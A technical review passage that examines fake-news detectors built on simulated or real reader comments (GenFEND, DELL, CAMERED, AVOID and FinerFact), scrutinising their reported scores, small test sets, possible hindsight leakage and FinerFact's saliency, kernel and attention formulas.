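The weights for gender, age and education add up to 1 and depend on the article and on how much the groups disagree. One fake story described a man who collapsed and died after finding that his wife had spent about 230,000 yuan in an online sale. GenFEND gave gender a weight of 0.54 for this story.

Nan and colleagues split both datasets by date. The table gives macro-F1 scores. In the rows marked "asked directly", the language model that wrote the comments also gave the verdict, without any training on the datasets.

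| Detector and evidence | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, article only | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| BERT, article and generated comments | 79.3 | 84.6 |
| BERT, article and real comments, processed by GenFEND | 78.1 | 83.9 |
| Language model asked directly, article only | 68.0 | 60.3 |
| Language model asked directly, with generated comments | 74.0 | 65.7 |
| Language model asked directly, with real comments | 76.0 | 63.6 |
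| CAS-FEND, a detector designed for real comments | 81.8 | 91.9 |

With generated comments, BERT correctly classified about 38 more of the 1,263 Weibo21 test items and about 42 more of the 1,327 from GossipCop. These gains are larger and more believable than those from tests on a hundred articles. But BERT processed at most 170 tokens (words or pieces of words) per article. If GPT-3.5 wrote its comments from the full text, some of the improvement may come from passages beyond that limit.

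Nan and colleagues suggest that generated comments can be more useful than real ones. The BERT rows support this, but GenFEND requires a comment from every profile, so when the researchers used real comments, they had to fill the many empty groups with blank text. CAS-FEND, which has no such requirement, did much better with real comments than BERT did with generated ones, especially on GossipCop. A similar comparison using dEFEND, another comment-based detector, is also inconclusive. Its scores for "generated" comments match those of the version that had both real and generated comments, so they show that generated comments add something to real ones, but not that they can replace them.

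The generated comments helped with a rumour that a driver who had caused a crash was mentally ill. Real commenters were mostly cynical about money and connections, while one of the simulated readers asked whether the report was reliable. The generated comments did not help with a fake story about a foreign teacher in Guangzhou who supposedly rewarded good marks with sex. The simulated readers were shocked and called for punishment, but Nan and colleagues found no comments questioning why someone had published the story. If a language model doesn't recognise that a story is false, the comments it writes for all 30 simulated readers will treat the story as true.

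### Reply threads and trained commenters

*DELL* (Wan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) simulates a discussion among readers, whereas GenFEND's readers never respond to one another. Mistral-7B, a small open language model, generates the comments of simulated users with seven attributes, including age, income and political leaning. Each user comments on the article or replies to an existing comment, producing a branching network of replies.

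The language model then analyses the material in six ways. It identifies the emotions in the article, the article's angle on its subject, and any propaganda techniques. It also adds Wikipedia passages about the people and places mentioned, and checks whether linked texts agree and whether one responds to the other. Wan and colleagues train a separate classifier, or "expert", with each kind of analysis, and ChatGPT combines the experts' predictions.

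On PHEME, the tweets about breaking news, DELL reached a macro-F1 of 82.0, compared with 79.9 for the best rival. On LLM-mis, a set of articles that includes machine-written misinformation, it reached 92.8, compared with 88.8. Every accuracy is a whole percentage, so each test set seems to have only 100 items, and DELL's leads would amount to two and four items. When Nan and colleagues retested DELL on their own split of LLM-mis, its best version classified 88 of 101 articles correctly. Plain BERT got 87 right, and the best version of GenFEND got 90.

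It is also unclear how much the simulated discussion contributes. When Wan and colleagues gradually removed the generated comments from the LLM-mis test set, DELL's score hardly changed. They present this as robustness, but it also suggests that the comments on a new article matter little once the system has been trained. The comments did have some effect, since those from only Republican or only Democratic users generally gave worse results than a mixture. The Wikipedia passages are a separate problem for early detection because an entry retrieved years after an event may describe how it turned out.

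General-purpose models also tend to write comments that don't sound like those on social media. In *Collaboration and Controversy Among Experts*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a comment generator on real comments. Their system, CAMERED, adds ten small trainable modules to a language model and activates them in different random combinations to vary the comments. It also trains on short descriptions of the people and things named in a post, although GPT-2, an old and unreliable model, wrote them. A *discriminator*, a classifier trained to tell the generator's style from that of real commenters, pushes the generator towards the real style.

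Wang and colleagues tested detection shortly after publication, when each post had two real comments. CAMERED generated 14 more per post, which raised their detector's macro-F1 from 75.0 to 79.5 on Twitter16 and from 86.6 to 88.6 on Weibo20, a Chinese rumour dataset. The Weibo20 gain is more reliable because it corresponds to about 26 of 1,274 posts, compared with three or four of 77 on Twitter16. A program could also largely predict Twitter16's labels from the dates. CAMERED's comments were more varied and more like real ones than those generated by GenFEND and DELL.

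Some of CAMERED's benefit may come just from giving the detector as many comments as it had in training. On Twitter16, a BERT-based detector trained with 16 comments per post scored 74.2 when it had only two at test time. The same detector trained with two comments scored 75.1. Detectors apparently perform worse when they have fewer comments than they had in training, and adding plausible comments partly fixes this even if the comments contain no useful evidence.

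### AVOID: simulating how an article spreads

Real sharing produces a propagation structure as well as text, and many successful detectors use that structure. In *Structure-aware Propagation Generation with Large Language Models for Fake News Detection*, Chen, Wei and colleagues try to make generated discussions follow the structure of real ones. Gu and colleagues' AVOID, proposed in January 2026, goes further and simulates users who decide whether to pass a story on.

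Simulation is expensive, so AVOID first runs a cheap BERT classifier on the article. If p is the probability that BERT assigns to "fake", the classifier's confidence is

confidence = the larger of p and 1 − p.

BERT's prediction has a confidence of 0.97 for an article with p = 0.97 or p = 0.03, and AVOID accepts it. For an article with p = 0.55, the confidence is only 0.55. If this is below a chosen threshold, AVOID starts a simulation.

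The simulated users are *agents*, copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3 instructed to behave like a particular person, such as a strong Trump supporter. Gu and colleagues base these personas on real comments on the training articles, without using the articles' labels. They group the articles by topic, then group the comments on each topic by viewpoint. From each viewpoint group, they select a few comments that are typical of it but differ from one another. DeepSeek-V3 writes a persona from these comments and tests it by writing a comment in character. If the cosine similarity between that comment and the centre of a sample of real comments is below 0.7, the model revises the persona and tries again.

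Most agents are *diffusers*, which represent ordinary users and can comment on a story, forward it, like it or just view it. Each diffuser has a short-term memory of what its friends have recently posted and a long-term memory of earlier topics. In one simulation, an agent playing a Trump supporter received a claim about a suspicious spike in votes at 3 a.m. The agent retrieved an earlier belief that the investigation into collusion with Russia was a witch hunt, and immediately shared the claim.

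A few agents are *verifiers*. Gu and colleagues base them on the most influential 5% of users, keeping comments that take a clear position and support it, for instance by citing official sources or scientific papers. Verifiers can do everything diffusers can, and can also check a story with outside tools and warn other users about it. They keep notes on how to judge stories, and revise these notes when the true label shows that a judgment was wrong. Using the true label this way is fair only on training articles. Gu and colleagues state that they created the personas and set up the agents from training data alone, but they don't say whether the revisions also used only training data.

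The agents are connected in a network copied from real users. A story starts with a few randomly chosen agents and spreads step by step, up to a fixed depth. AVOID records who influenced whom as a graph, then converts the graph and the article's text each into a list of numbers.

Because simulations contain mistakes, Gu and colleagues train the system to make the two representations similar. If q(text) and q(spread) are the ranges of codes that the text and the simulated spread suggest, the penalty for a mismatch is

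L = ½ × [D(q(text), q(spread)) + D(q(spread), q(text))].

A gate like the one in Guo and colleagues' model then mixes the text with the simulated spread, and can give most of the weight to the text when the simulation looks unreliable. The mismatch penalty treats whatever the text and the simulated reactions share as useful and the rest as noise. This is sensible for invented reactions, but with real comments it could discard the most valuable evidence, such as a witness's correction that has no counterpart in the article.

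### Results with little or no real spread

Gu and colleagues tested AVOID on PolitiFact-P and GossipCop-P, the versions of the two datasets with a full record of spread. The detectors received no real interactions at stage 0. At the later stages, those that analyse spread received the earliest 10% or 30% of each article's interactions. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Detector | PolitiFact-P: none | 10% | 30% | GossipCop-P: none | 10% | 30% |
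|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.4 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| L-Defense | 88.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| BREAK | 87.2 | 87.4 | 87.4 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| BiGCN (real spread) | – | 66.1 | 77.7 | – | 82.4 | 84.1 |
| UPFD (real spread) | – | 86.0 | 88.6 | – | 82.4 | 86.7 |
| PSGT (real spread) | – | 86.3 | 87.2 | – | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| AVOID | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |

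AVOID's score stays the same across the stages because it never uses the real interactions. L-Defense has a language model extract evidence and write justifications, while BREAK analyses the links between an article's sentences and pictures. The three detectors in the middle of the table can't run without real interactions, and BiGCN does very badly on PolitiFact-P when it has only a few. Even with 30% of the interactions, none of the three matches AVOID.

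AVOID's 2.8-point lead over L-Defense on PolitiFact-P amounts to about three articles, because the test set holds only about 98. With so few articles, chance could move a score of 90.8% by nearly six points in either direction. On GossipCop-P, which has about 1,137 test articles, AVOID's 1.5-point lead over BREAK amounts to about 17 articles. This is better evidence, although a different split of the data might still change the result.

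Gu and colleagues also left some of the strongest rivals out of the stage 0 test, including ARG, a small detector that uses a large model's written reasoning. On the larger PolitiFact collection without spread data, ARG scored 92.6%, better than both BREAK and L-Defense but below AVOID's 96.0%. SheepDog scored 91.3% and GenFEND 89.9%. On the full GossipCop and Weibo collections, AVOID led the best rival by about two points, 88.2% to 86.4% and 93.6% to 91.8%.

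Gu and colleagues tested AVOID by removing its parts one at a time. Accuracy dropped substantially when they replaced the step that aligns the text with the simulated spread by just joining the two representations. Removing the verifiers also clearly lowered accuracy, and removing the images lowered it by less. Removing the personas lowered it consistently. Removing the BERT filter, so that AVOID simulated the spread of every article, improved results by about 1.2% on PolitiFact, 0.6% on GossipCop and 0.8% on Weibo, but used more than three times as many tokens. With the filter, AVOID used a moderate number of tokens compared with other detectors that rely on large language models, and the fewest on Weibo.

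AVOID uses images as well as text, so it is not a text-only detector. Images are usually present at publication, so using them is compatible with early detection, but BERT and L-Defense did not have them. Fewer than half the PolitiFact-P articles include an image.

### Realistic on average

Gu and colleagues compared their simulated sharing with the real sharing of the same articles. On PolitiFact-P, the simulated chains of sharing averaged 4.5 steps deep, compared with 4.2 for the real ones. About 58% of the simulated comments were positive and 32% negative, compared with 55% and 36% of the real ones. As in the real data, simulated reactions to celebrity news were far less negative than those to political news.

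These are averages over whole datasets, but a detector can use only the reaction to the story it is judging. A simulator could match the averages and still get the reaction to each story wrong, for instance by having readers doubt the true stories and believe the fake ones.

Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, measured this difference directly. They collected 9,947 comments from 207 Reddit communities on 2,166 news articles about COVID-19, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview write a comment on each article. In one version of the test, the models received only the article. In a second, they also received the community's name. In a third, they received its description as well and had to reason step by step before writing.

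Information about the communities made the simulated averages more realistic and helped the models predict which communities were generally more positive. But whichever instructions the models received, their comments matched the real attitude to a particular article (positive, negative or neutral) only 59% to 63% of the time, compared with 40% for a tone chosen at random. The comments were also too negative about news that real readers had received positively or neutrally.

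Generated comments can match the average rate of sarcasm in real ones and still be sarcastic about the wrong articles. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic, compared with 37% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from the article alone. Adding the community's description and step-by-step reasoning lowered the model's share to 22%, but its comments then had the right tone for the particular article less often, 31% of the time instead of 36%.

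Profiles based on age or education may have limited value for the same reason. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared language models with simpler statistical methods at predicting how individuals would answer survey questions. None of the language models beat the best simple method, and larger models did not solve the problem. *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) criticises detectors such as GenFEND and DELL for assuming that people with the same attributes will behave alike. Its own system builds a profile of each user from the news they engaged with in the past, and revises the profile until it correctly predicts those choices. But the system needs to know which users have engaged with a new article, so it can't run when the article is published.

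Simulated reactions can be realistic in other respects. *Augur* (2026) describes a system that simulates public reactions to changes in products and policies. Four language models judged that it anticipated between 67% and 90% of the concerns that the public later raised. This measure doesn't penalise the system for predicting concerns that nobody raised, and listing plausible objections is easier than predicting the balance of opinion about one news story. Still, the result suggests that simulated reactions can help a detector identify questions worth asking about an article.

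### Where the extra accuracy comes from

A real commenter may have been at the scene, or may have called the hospital. A simulated one has only the article and whatever the language model learned in training. In terms of probability,

P(fake | article, reactions, model) = P(fake | article, model),

where "model" stands for everything stored in the language model. Anyone who could make perfect use of the article and the model would gain nothing from the reactions. This holds for any simulation, however realistic, as long as the agents don't consult other sources.

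Generated reactions can still be a legitimate way to improve early detection, because real classifiers are far from perfect. GLM-4's score on Weibo21 rose from 68.0 to 74.0 when it considered comments it had generated itself. Writing the comments presumably led the model to work through objections that it would have skipped if asked for an immediate verdict. The comments can also give a small detector such as BERT some of the larger model's general knowledge, for example that a miracle cure is implausible.

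As in other tests on old articles, the language model may have memorized how a story ended. An agent that declines to share a hoax, or a verifier that warns others about it, may be repeating a debunking from the training text. GenFEND, which uses GPT-3.5, has the same problem. Gu and colleagues create the personas using only old comments, but that doesn't prevent it.

AVOID's verifiers can also use fact-checking tools, and Gu and colleagues don't describe any rule that limits these tools to sources older than the article. A verifier that searches the web for a claim from 2016 may well find the PolitiFact ruling that supplied the label. Removing the verifiers lowered accuracy, so the tools may account for some of AVOID's success. Because the tools let AVOID compare the article with outside evidence, its results don't measure what a simulated crowd alone can add to the text.

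A rough calculation suggests that the simulation supplies a great deal of information. The main PolitiFact test set has about 148 articles, of which BERT misclassified about 29 and AVOID about six. AVOID keeps BERT's verdict when BERT is confident, so all of the improvement must come from the articles it simulated. Simulating every article takes more than three times as many tokens as simulating only these, which implies that there were fewer than 50 of them. BERT must have been wrong about nearly half of these articles, while AVOID was right about roughly nine in ten. Better analysis of the text and the use of images could explain part of this improvement. But the agents may also have recognised the stories or looked them up, which could explain how reactions that contain no new observations improved the results so much on the hardest articles.

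One case where the agents behaved unrealistically shows most clearly that their own judgement affects the simulation. A PolitiFact story alleged that Barack Obama was leading a coup, with secret meetings in tunnels and a plot to reduce the population by targeting Trump supporters. Many people shared it in reality, but only a handful of agents took part in the simulation, and the story quickly died out. Gu and colleagues explain that the agents treated the story as too implausible and inflammatory to pass on. They add that this fits the underlying model's safety training, which discourages spreading sensational and harmful stories.

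The simulation failed to predict what people would do, but that failure may have helped the detector. If the agents do not share implausible stories, a classifier can learn that a very small simulated audience is a sign of fake news, even though the real audience was large. The simulated spread would then be an indirect measure of how plausible DeepSeek-V3 rates the article. It would also depend on the model, because agents run on one with different safety training might share the same story widely.

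To test whether the crowd adds anything beyond DeepSeek-V3's own opinion, one could ask the model directly for its verdict and reasons and give those to the same text classifier. Gu and colleagues' experiments don't include this comparison. Ruling out hindsight as well would require articles published after the model's release and verifiers without access to later sources.

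## FinerFact: how fine-grained reasoning works

FinerFact, which Jin, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Towards Fine-Grained Reasoning for Fake News Detection* (2022), takes as input an article, the social media posts about it and the users who wrote those posts. Unlike AVOID, which simulates readers so that it can run at publication, FinerFact can't judge an article that nobody has discussed yet. Jin and colleagues accept this limitation. They think detectors that rely on content can work early but perform worse because they ignore other kinds of evidence.

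FinerFact is designed to compare evidence word by word. Earlier detectors that used readers' posts either did not compare them with the article or compared whole sentences and posts, which can miss a single revealing word. FinerFact first selects a small sample of posts and users and groups them by topic. It then compares the groups with one another and combines the verdicts it reaches for each.

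### The "property" example

Jin and colleagues explain the idea with a story that the website FreedomCrossroads.us published on 20 June 2017. According to the story, a steel drum buried on Bill and Hillary Clinton's property in Chappaqua, New York, contained parts of three women who had gone missing in the mid-1970s. PolitiFact found no evidence for any of this. The story's photograph came from a 2012 case in South Carolina.

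Jin and colleagues sort some readers' posts about the story into four groups:

| Group | What the posts contain | Suggests the story is | Linking words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The evidence is in the barrels and the Clintons own the property, so arrest them | True | property, damn |
| 2 | Hillary Clinton was hiding bodies, and the Clintons persecuted the writer's family | True | hell |
| 3 | The women were dead before the Clintons bought the property | Fake | property |
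| 4 | The site is satire, meant to give "fist-shakers a reason to hate" | Fake | hate |

The groups have little in common as whole texts, but a person can connect them through single words. "Property" links the accusation in group 1 to the objection in group 3. "Damn", "hell" and "hate" link groups 1, 2 and 4, and suggest that some people are repeating the accusation because they hate the Clintons. A user called Alice posted in both groups 1 and 2, which strengthens that suspicion. These are subtle clues, which help establish the truth only when combined with other evidence.

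The satire post in group 4 is much stronger evidence than the objection in group 3. The objection weakens the case against the Clintons more than it weakens the report of a discovery, because investigators could have found the women's remains on the property even if the women died before the Clintons bought it. The satire post repeats the website's own footer, which PolitiFact quotes as describing the site's stories as "works of pure satirical fiction". The footer was probably there when the story came out, so a detector that processed the whole web page might have found this clue without waiting for comments. FinerFact could use it only because a reader copied it into a post.

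The story is an illustration of what the model is meant to do. Jin and colleagues don't report FinerFact's verdict on it.

### Scoring users, posts and keywords

A popular story can attract more posts than a detector can compare word by word. Jin and colleagues report that ranking 240,000 posts, users and keywords takes 620 seconds. When they skipped the ranking and tried to compare everything, their graphics processor ran out of memory.

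FinerFact ranks the evidence by *saliency*, a score for how important each item seems. Three formulas give the starting scores:

saliency(user) = ln[(followers + θ)² × (lists + θ) ÷ (friends + θ)]

saliency(post) = ln(retweets + 1) + θ

saliency(keyword) = ln(occurrences + 1) + θ

"Friends" is Twitter's name for the accounts a user follows, and "lists" is the number of other people's reading lists that include the user. The small constant θ prevents the program from dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero.

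Take a user with 10,000 followers, 50 lists and 500 friends. Ignoring θ, the score is

ln(10,000² × 50 ÷ 500) = ln 10,000,000 ≈ 16.1.

Doubling the followers adds 1.4 to the score, doubling the lists adds 0.7, and doubling the friends subtracts 0.7. A post with 99 retweets scores about 4.6, and a keyword that occurs 20 times scores about 3.0.

The user formula comes from *Predicting and Characterising User Impact on Twitter* (Lampos, Aletras and colleagues, 2014), which used data from 38,020 British accounts to predict a user's impact from things the user controls, such as what they tweet about. The formula gives higher scores to users with larger audiences and does not include the accuracy of their earlier posts.

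The user score also behaves oddly for small accounts. According to Jin and colleagues, θ keeps every user's score positive, but the value in their supplement, 0.001, is too small to do that. An account with 100 followers, 200 friends and no lists scores about −3.0. If one person adds the account to a list, its score rises to 3.9. To gain as much from followers alone, the account would need about 32 times as many followers.

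### Spreading saliency through the network

The starting scores treat every item separately. FinerFact then adjusts them with *mutual reinforcement*, a method from *Twitter Topic Summarization by Ranking Tweets Using Social Influence and Content Quality* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2012). A post is more important if its author and words are important. In turn, users are more important if they write important posts, and words are more important if they appear in them.

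Duan and colleagues used this to summarise what people were saying about a topic. They favoured influential users, who have larger audiences and, the researchers observed, tend to write clearer and more informative tweets. These are sensible reasons to choose a tweet for a summary, but weaker reasons to use it to decide whether a news story is true.

FinerFact builds a network of posts, users and keywords with these connections:

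- Two posts are connected according to how many words they share, measured by cosine similarity.
- Two users are connected if one commented on the other's post.
- Two keywords are connected if they occur together.
- A user is connected to every post they wrote.
- A keyword is connected to every post and user that mentioned it.

Connections between items of the same type get a weight of 1, and those between different types get 0.5. The program then normalises all the connection strengths and updates the scores repeatedly:

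R(i+1) = d × A × R(i) + (1 − d) × E

E is the list of starting scores, R(i) is the list of scores after i rounds, and A is the table of connection strengths. The constant d is 0.85, a value that Duan et al. and Jin et al. both took from PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. In each round, an item's new score is 85% of what it receives from its neighbours plus 15% of its own starting score. Duan et al. cite a proof that scores in this kind of three-part network settle at fixed values.

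A small example network shows how a post's author affects its ranking. Suppose that two posts have nine retweets each, so both start at 2.3. The user with 10,000 followers wrote one, and the user with 100 followers, now on a single list, wrote the other. If each post is connected only to its author, with a normalised strength of 1, the scores settle at about 8.7 for the popular user's post and 3.0 for the other.

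Duan and colleagues' network also included an estimate of each tweet's quality, based on how readable and informative it was. FinerFact uses the number of retweets instead. Saliency therefore measures attention, so a celebrity's false accusation can easily outrank a correction from a local reporter with few followers.

Jin and colleagues argue that the first stage doesn't need to be very accurate, because the second stage can cope with some irrelevant posts. This is fair for bad evidence that gets included, but the second stage can't recover a good post that the first stage left out.

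### Grouping the evidence by topic

Taking only the highest-scoring posts could give a one-sided sample. In the Clinton example, people who hate the Clintons might write most of the popular posts, and the post about satire would never reach the second stage. Jin and colleagues have FinerFact choose evidence from several topics, following the principle that good journalism covers more than one viewpoint.

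It finds the topics with *latent Dirichlet allocation* (LDA), a statistical method from 2003 that looks for words that tend to occur in the same texts. LDA describes each topic as a set of probabilities for words and each text as a mixture of topics. One topic might give high probabilities to "property", "barrels" and "bodies", for example. FinerFact applies LDA to the article's sentences and the posts together, so the same topics cover both. It then takes the seven most probable keywords of each topic and computes

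saliency(topic) = P(keyword 1 | topic) × R(keyword 1) + … + P(keyword 7 | topic) × R(keyword 7).

If the word "property" has a probability of 0.2 in a topic and a saliency of 5, it adds 1 to that topic's score. FinerFact keeps the five topics with the highest scores. For each one, it selects the three sentences of the article that best fit the topic and uses them as the claims. It then randomly draws six posts and 32 users connected to the topic, favoring the more salient ones. The second stage therefore compares at most 30 posts, however many the story attracts.

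The result is a small network of groups, each with a topic, claims, posts and users. An earlier fact-checking system connected two pieces of text only if they shared enough words. Jin and colleagues rejected this rule because it would miss the link between different words such as "damn", "hell" and "hate". FinerFact connects every group to every other, and the second stage learns which connections matter.

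This procedure does not match the Clinton example. The example's four groups divide the posts by what they imply about the story, whereas LDA divides texts by vocabulary. Posts that accuse the Clintons and posts that defend them may both be about the property, so LDA could well put them in the same group. The model could still compare them within that group, but not through the links between groups that the example is supposed to illustrate. LDA also works poorly on short texts such as tweets. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest versions designed for short texts as a future improvement.

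### The network that FinerFact extends

For the second stage, Jin and colleagues adapted the kernel graph attention network (KGAT). Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) designed KGAT in *Fine-grained Fact Verification with Kernel Graph Attention Network* to determine whether five sentences retrieved from Wikipedia support a short claim, refute it or don't settle it.

One of their examples is the claim "Al Jardine is an American rhythm guitarist." The first retrieved sentence describes Jardine as an American musician but doesn't mention what he plays. The second describes him as the band's rhythm guitarist but doesn't mention his nationality. Neither sentence is enough alone. When KGAT compares the second sentence with the first, it gives the most weight to "rhythm guitarist", which is the missing information. It also gives extra weight to "Al Jardine", which helps to confirm that both sentences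 are about the same person. (The fifth retrieved sentence is about a rock climber called Ray Jardine.)

KGAT treats each sentence, paired with the claim, as a node in a network. Every node receives information from the others and produces its own verdict, and the final verdict is a weighted average. KGAT differs from earlier networks in how it calculates attention. In Liu and colleagues' tests, ordinary attention spread its weight almost evenly over the sentences and words, while KGAT's attention was concentrated on a few of them. The sentence KGAT ranked first was enough to cover nearly 80% of the evidence that human annotators had marked as correct.

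Replacing ordinary attention with KGAT's version had a modest effect on verdicts. Liu and colleagues used a score that counts a verdict only if the system also retrieved a complete set of evidence. On the 1,960 claims that needed more than one piece of evidence, this score rose from 38.2 to 39.2, but accuracy without the evidence requirement fell slightly, from 66.1% to 65.9%. On the 11,372 claims that needed only one piece, the score rose from 77.4 to 78.1.

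FinerFact uses a topic group where KGAT uses a Wikipedia sentence. This changes the task more than the mathematics. Liu and colleagues tested KGAT on a benchmark in which Wikipedia counts as reliable, so a sentence that contradicts a claim is evidence against the claim. But a reader's post can be a lie, a joke or a guess, so FinerFact has to learn from its training articles whether a post that agrees with a story makes the story more or less likely to be true.

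### Measuring how words match

FinerFact puts each group's claims and posts into one text and runs it through BERT. For any two groups q and v, the program then calculates the cosine similarity between every token in q and every token in v:

s(i, j) = cosine of token i in group q and token j in group v

These similarities form a table with a row for each token in q and a column for each token in v. Real groups contain dozens of tokens, so the table can have thousands of entries, most of them unimportant. The program summarises each row with *Gaussian kernels*, which count how many similarities fall near certain values.

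Xiong, Dai and colleagues (2017) developed this use of kernels for search engines in *End-to-End Neural Ad-hoc Ranking with Kernel Pooling*. In their example, a person searches for "pittsburgh hotel". Word embeddings may treat "hotel" as similar to "motel" and "pittsburgh" as similar to "boston", but the searcher would probably accept a page about a Pittsburgh motel and not one about a Boston hotel. A single average similarity can't capture this difference, so they counted close and loose matches separately and used training to set how much each kind should matter.

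The value of one kernel for token i is

K(i) = ln[e^(−(s(i,1) − μ)² ÷ 2σ²) + e^(−(s(i,2) − μ)² ÷ 2σ²) + …]

where μ is the kernel's centre and σ is its width. A similarity exactly at the centre adds 1 to the sum, and one far from the centre adds almost nothing. The sum is therefore a rough count of the tokens whose similarity to token i is close to μ.

Suppose that group 2 contained only three words, and that their similarities to "hate" in group 4 were 0.95, 0.30 and −0.10. With a width of 0.1, four of the kernels would give these results:

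| Kernel centre | Added by 0.95 | Added by 0.30 | Added by −0.10 | Kernel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0003 | −8.0 |

For the kernel centred on 0.9, the similarity of 0.95 is 0.05 away, so it adds e^(−0.0025 ÷ 0.02) = e^(−0.125) ≈ 0.88. The other two similarities add almost nothing, so the logarithm of the sum is about −0.125. A value near 0 means about one word has that level of similarity. Two words exactly at the centre would give ln 2, or about 0.69, and a large negative value means no words are at that level. Together, these values indicate that "hate" has one close match and one loose match in group 2.

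FinerFact uses eleven kernels. Ten have a width of 0.1 and centres spaced evenly between −1 and 1. The eleventh, meant to count exact matches, has its centre at 1 and a width of 0.001. Xiong and colleagues used fixed word embeddings, so two copies of a word always had a similarity of 1, but BERT's embedding of a word varies with the sentence. If "property" in group 1 and "property" in group 3 had a similarity of 0.99, the exact-match kernel would count e^(−50) of a match, which is effectively zero. This kernel probably contributes little to comparing words, and the one centred near 0.9 has to detect repeated words as well as near-synonyms.

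### From matching words to a group's verdict

The eleven kernel values for each token go into a small learned formula that produces a single score:

score(i) = w · K(i) + b

Here K(i) is the list of eleven kernel values, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. FinerFact then converts the scores of all the tokens in a group into attention weights, in the same way that a fine-tuned classifier converts its scores into probabilities. If "reason", "to" and "hate" were the only words in group 4 and had scores of 0, −1 and 2, their weights would be about 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84. The program uses these weights to average the tokens' lists of numbers, so "hate" would dominate the information that group 4 passes to group 2:

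message(4→2) = 0.11 × h(reason) + 0.04 × h(to) + 0.84 × h(hate)

The weights depend on which group receives the message. A different word in group 4 might stand out when the group is compared with group 1 instead of another group. Narrow kernels make this comparison fine-grained. If the kernels were infinitely wide, every token would have the same kernel values and weight, and the message would be a plain average of the text.

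The score depends only on how closely a token matches the tokens in the other group. Two words with the same number of matches, equally close, get the same weight, whatever they mean. Even "the" has close matches in almost any English text, so FinerFact has to learn which patterns of matches tend to belong to useful words.

Each group receives a message from every group and needs to decide how much weight to give each one. A second attention calculation does this. For every pair, a small neural network compares the message with the receiving group's own summary and produces a score, and the scores become weights that add up to 1. The group's final text description joins the weighted sum of the messages to its own summary:

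text(v) = [g(1→v) × message(1→v) + g(2→v) × message(2→v) + …, summary(v)]

FinerFact may cut off long texts. Jin and colleagues' published code builds on Liu and colleagues' program, and its data files have "130" in their names. Liu and colleagues cut every text off at 130 tokens. If FinerFact does the same, three news sentences and six posts would often not fit, and the posts at the end would be left out of the comparison.

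### Comparing the users

KGAT handles only text. Jin and colleagues added a second channel that compares users in different groups the way the first channel compares words.

FinerFact first describes each user with public account information, including the numbers of followers, friends, lists, favourites and posts, the length of the user's self-description, and whether the account is verified or shares its location. A *graph neural network* then combines each user's numbers with those of connected users. Two users with similar profiles can therefore get different descriptions if different people comment on their posts.

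FinerFact calculates the similarity between every user in one group and every user in another, applies kernels, and turns the results into attention weights. The network produces one description per user, so a user who appears in both groups should have a similarity of 1 to themselves. The exact-match kernel is probably of little use for comparing words, but it could be good at detecting people who post in several groups.

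The two channels also share information. When FinerFact decides how much weight group 2 should give to group 1, it uses both the words and the users, so hostile language and the presence of Alice can count together. The group's verdict then comes from both descriptions:

P(fake | v) = σ(w(text) · text(v) + w(users) · users(v) + b)

Here σ is the same function as in ENDEF, not the kernel width. Each verdict belongs to one group but already depends on messages from all the other groups.

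### Weighing the groups

In the last step, FinerFact gives each group an importance, and these add up to 1. Part of a group's importance comes from applying the kernels to its claims and posts, which measures how closely the posts match the parts of the article they are supposed to be about. The rest comes from the saliency scores of its posts, users and keywords. Jin and colleagues call this second part an *attention prior* because it reflects a judgement they made about importance before training.

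Training determines how strongly saliency affects a group's importance, but the weights can't be negative, so a rise in the saliency of a group's posts can never reduce the group's importance. If false rumours in the training data tended to come from popular accounts, FinerFact could not use this part of the formula to give those accounts less influence. It would have to correct for them elsewhere, for example in the groups' verdicts.

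The final probability is the sum of the groups' verdicts, each multiplied by the group's importance:

P(fake) = P(fake | group 1) × P(group 1) + P(fake | group 2) × P(group 2) + …

With invented numbers for the Clinton story, the four groups might give probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.85 and 0.90 that the story is fake. If groups 1 and 2 have an importance of 0.15 each and groups 3 and 4 have 0.35 each, the result is

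0.40 × 0.15 + 0.35 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.35 + 0.90 × 0.35 = 0.725.

If the importances were reversed, with 0.35 for each of the two groups that believe the story, the result would be 0.525, barely on the "fake" side. The popularity of the people who believe a story can therefore affect the verdict even when the evidence in every group stays the same.

FinerFact learns by comparing this final probability with the article's true label. The loss is essentially the one Pelrine and colleagues used for fine-tuning, with an added penalty on very large parameters. The published formula has a plus sign where it needs a minus, presumably a misprint, because as printed it would reward the model for classifying real articles as fake. Training adjusts BERT, both channels and the importance weights together, but leaves the saliency formulas and the topic model unchanged.

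### What "reasoning" means here

Jin and colleagues define reasoning as "consciously applying logic for truth seeking" and present FinerFact as a step towards it. They claim that the order of FinerFact's operations resembles the way people process information, not that the program is conscious.

Jin and colleagues base this on a model that the communication researcher Annie Lang published in 2000. It divides message processing into encoding, storage and retrieval. Storage means selecting important information and linking it in memory, which Jin and colleagues compare to choosing and grouping the evidence. Retrieval means reactivating stored information through those links, which they compare to the exchange of messages between groups. *The Limited Capacity Model of Motivated Mediated Message Processing*, a review of two decades of research on Lang's model, describes it as a way to study how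 people, whose mental capacity is limited, select and process media messages and how the messages affect them. The model doesn't explain how to draw a valid conclusion from evidence, so following it can't make a detector logical.

FinerFact has learned which patterns of matching words and users, combined with BERT's representation of the text, go with the labels "fake" and "real". It has no rules of inference, such as "if the women died before the purchase, the Clintons are less likely to be responsible", and it doesn't write out its reasoning in words, as a large language model can.

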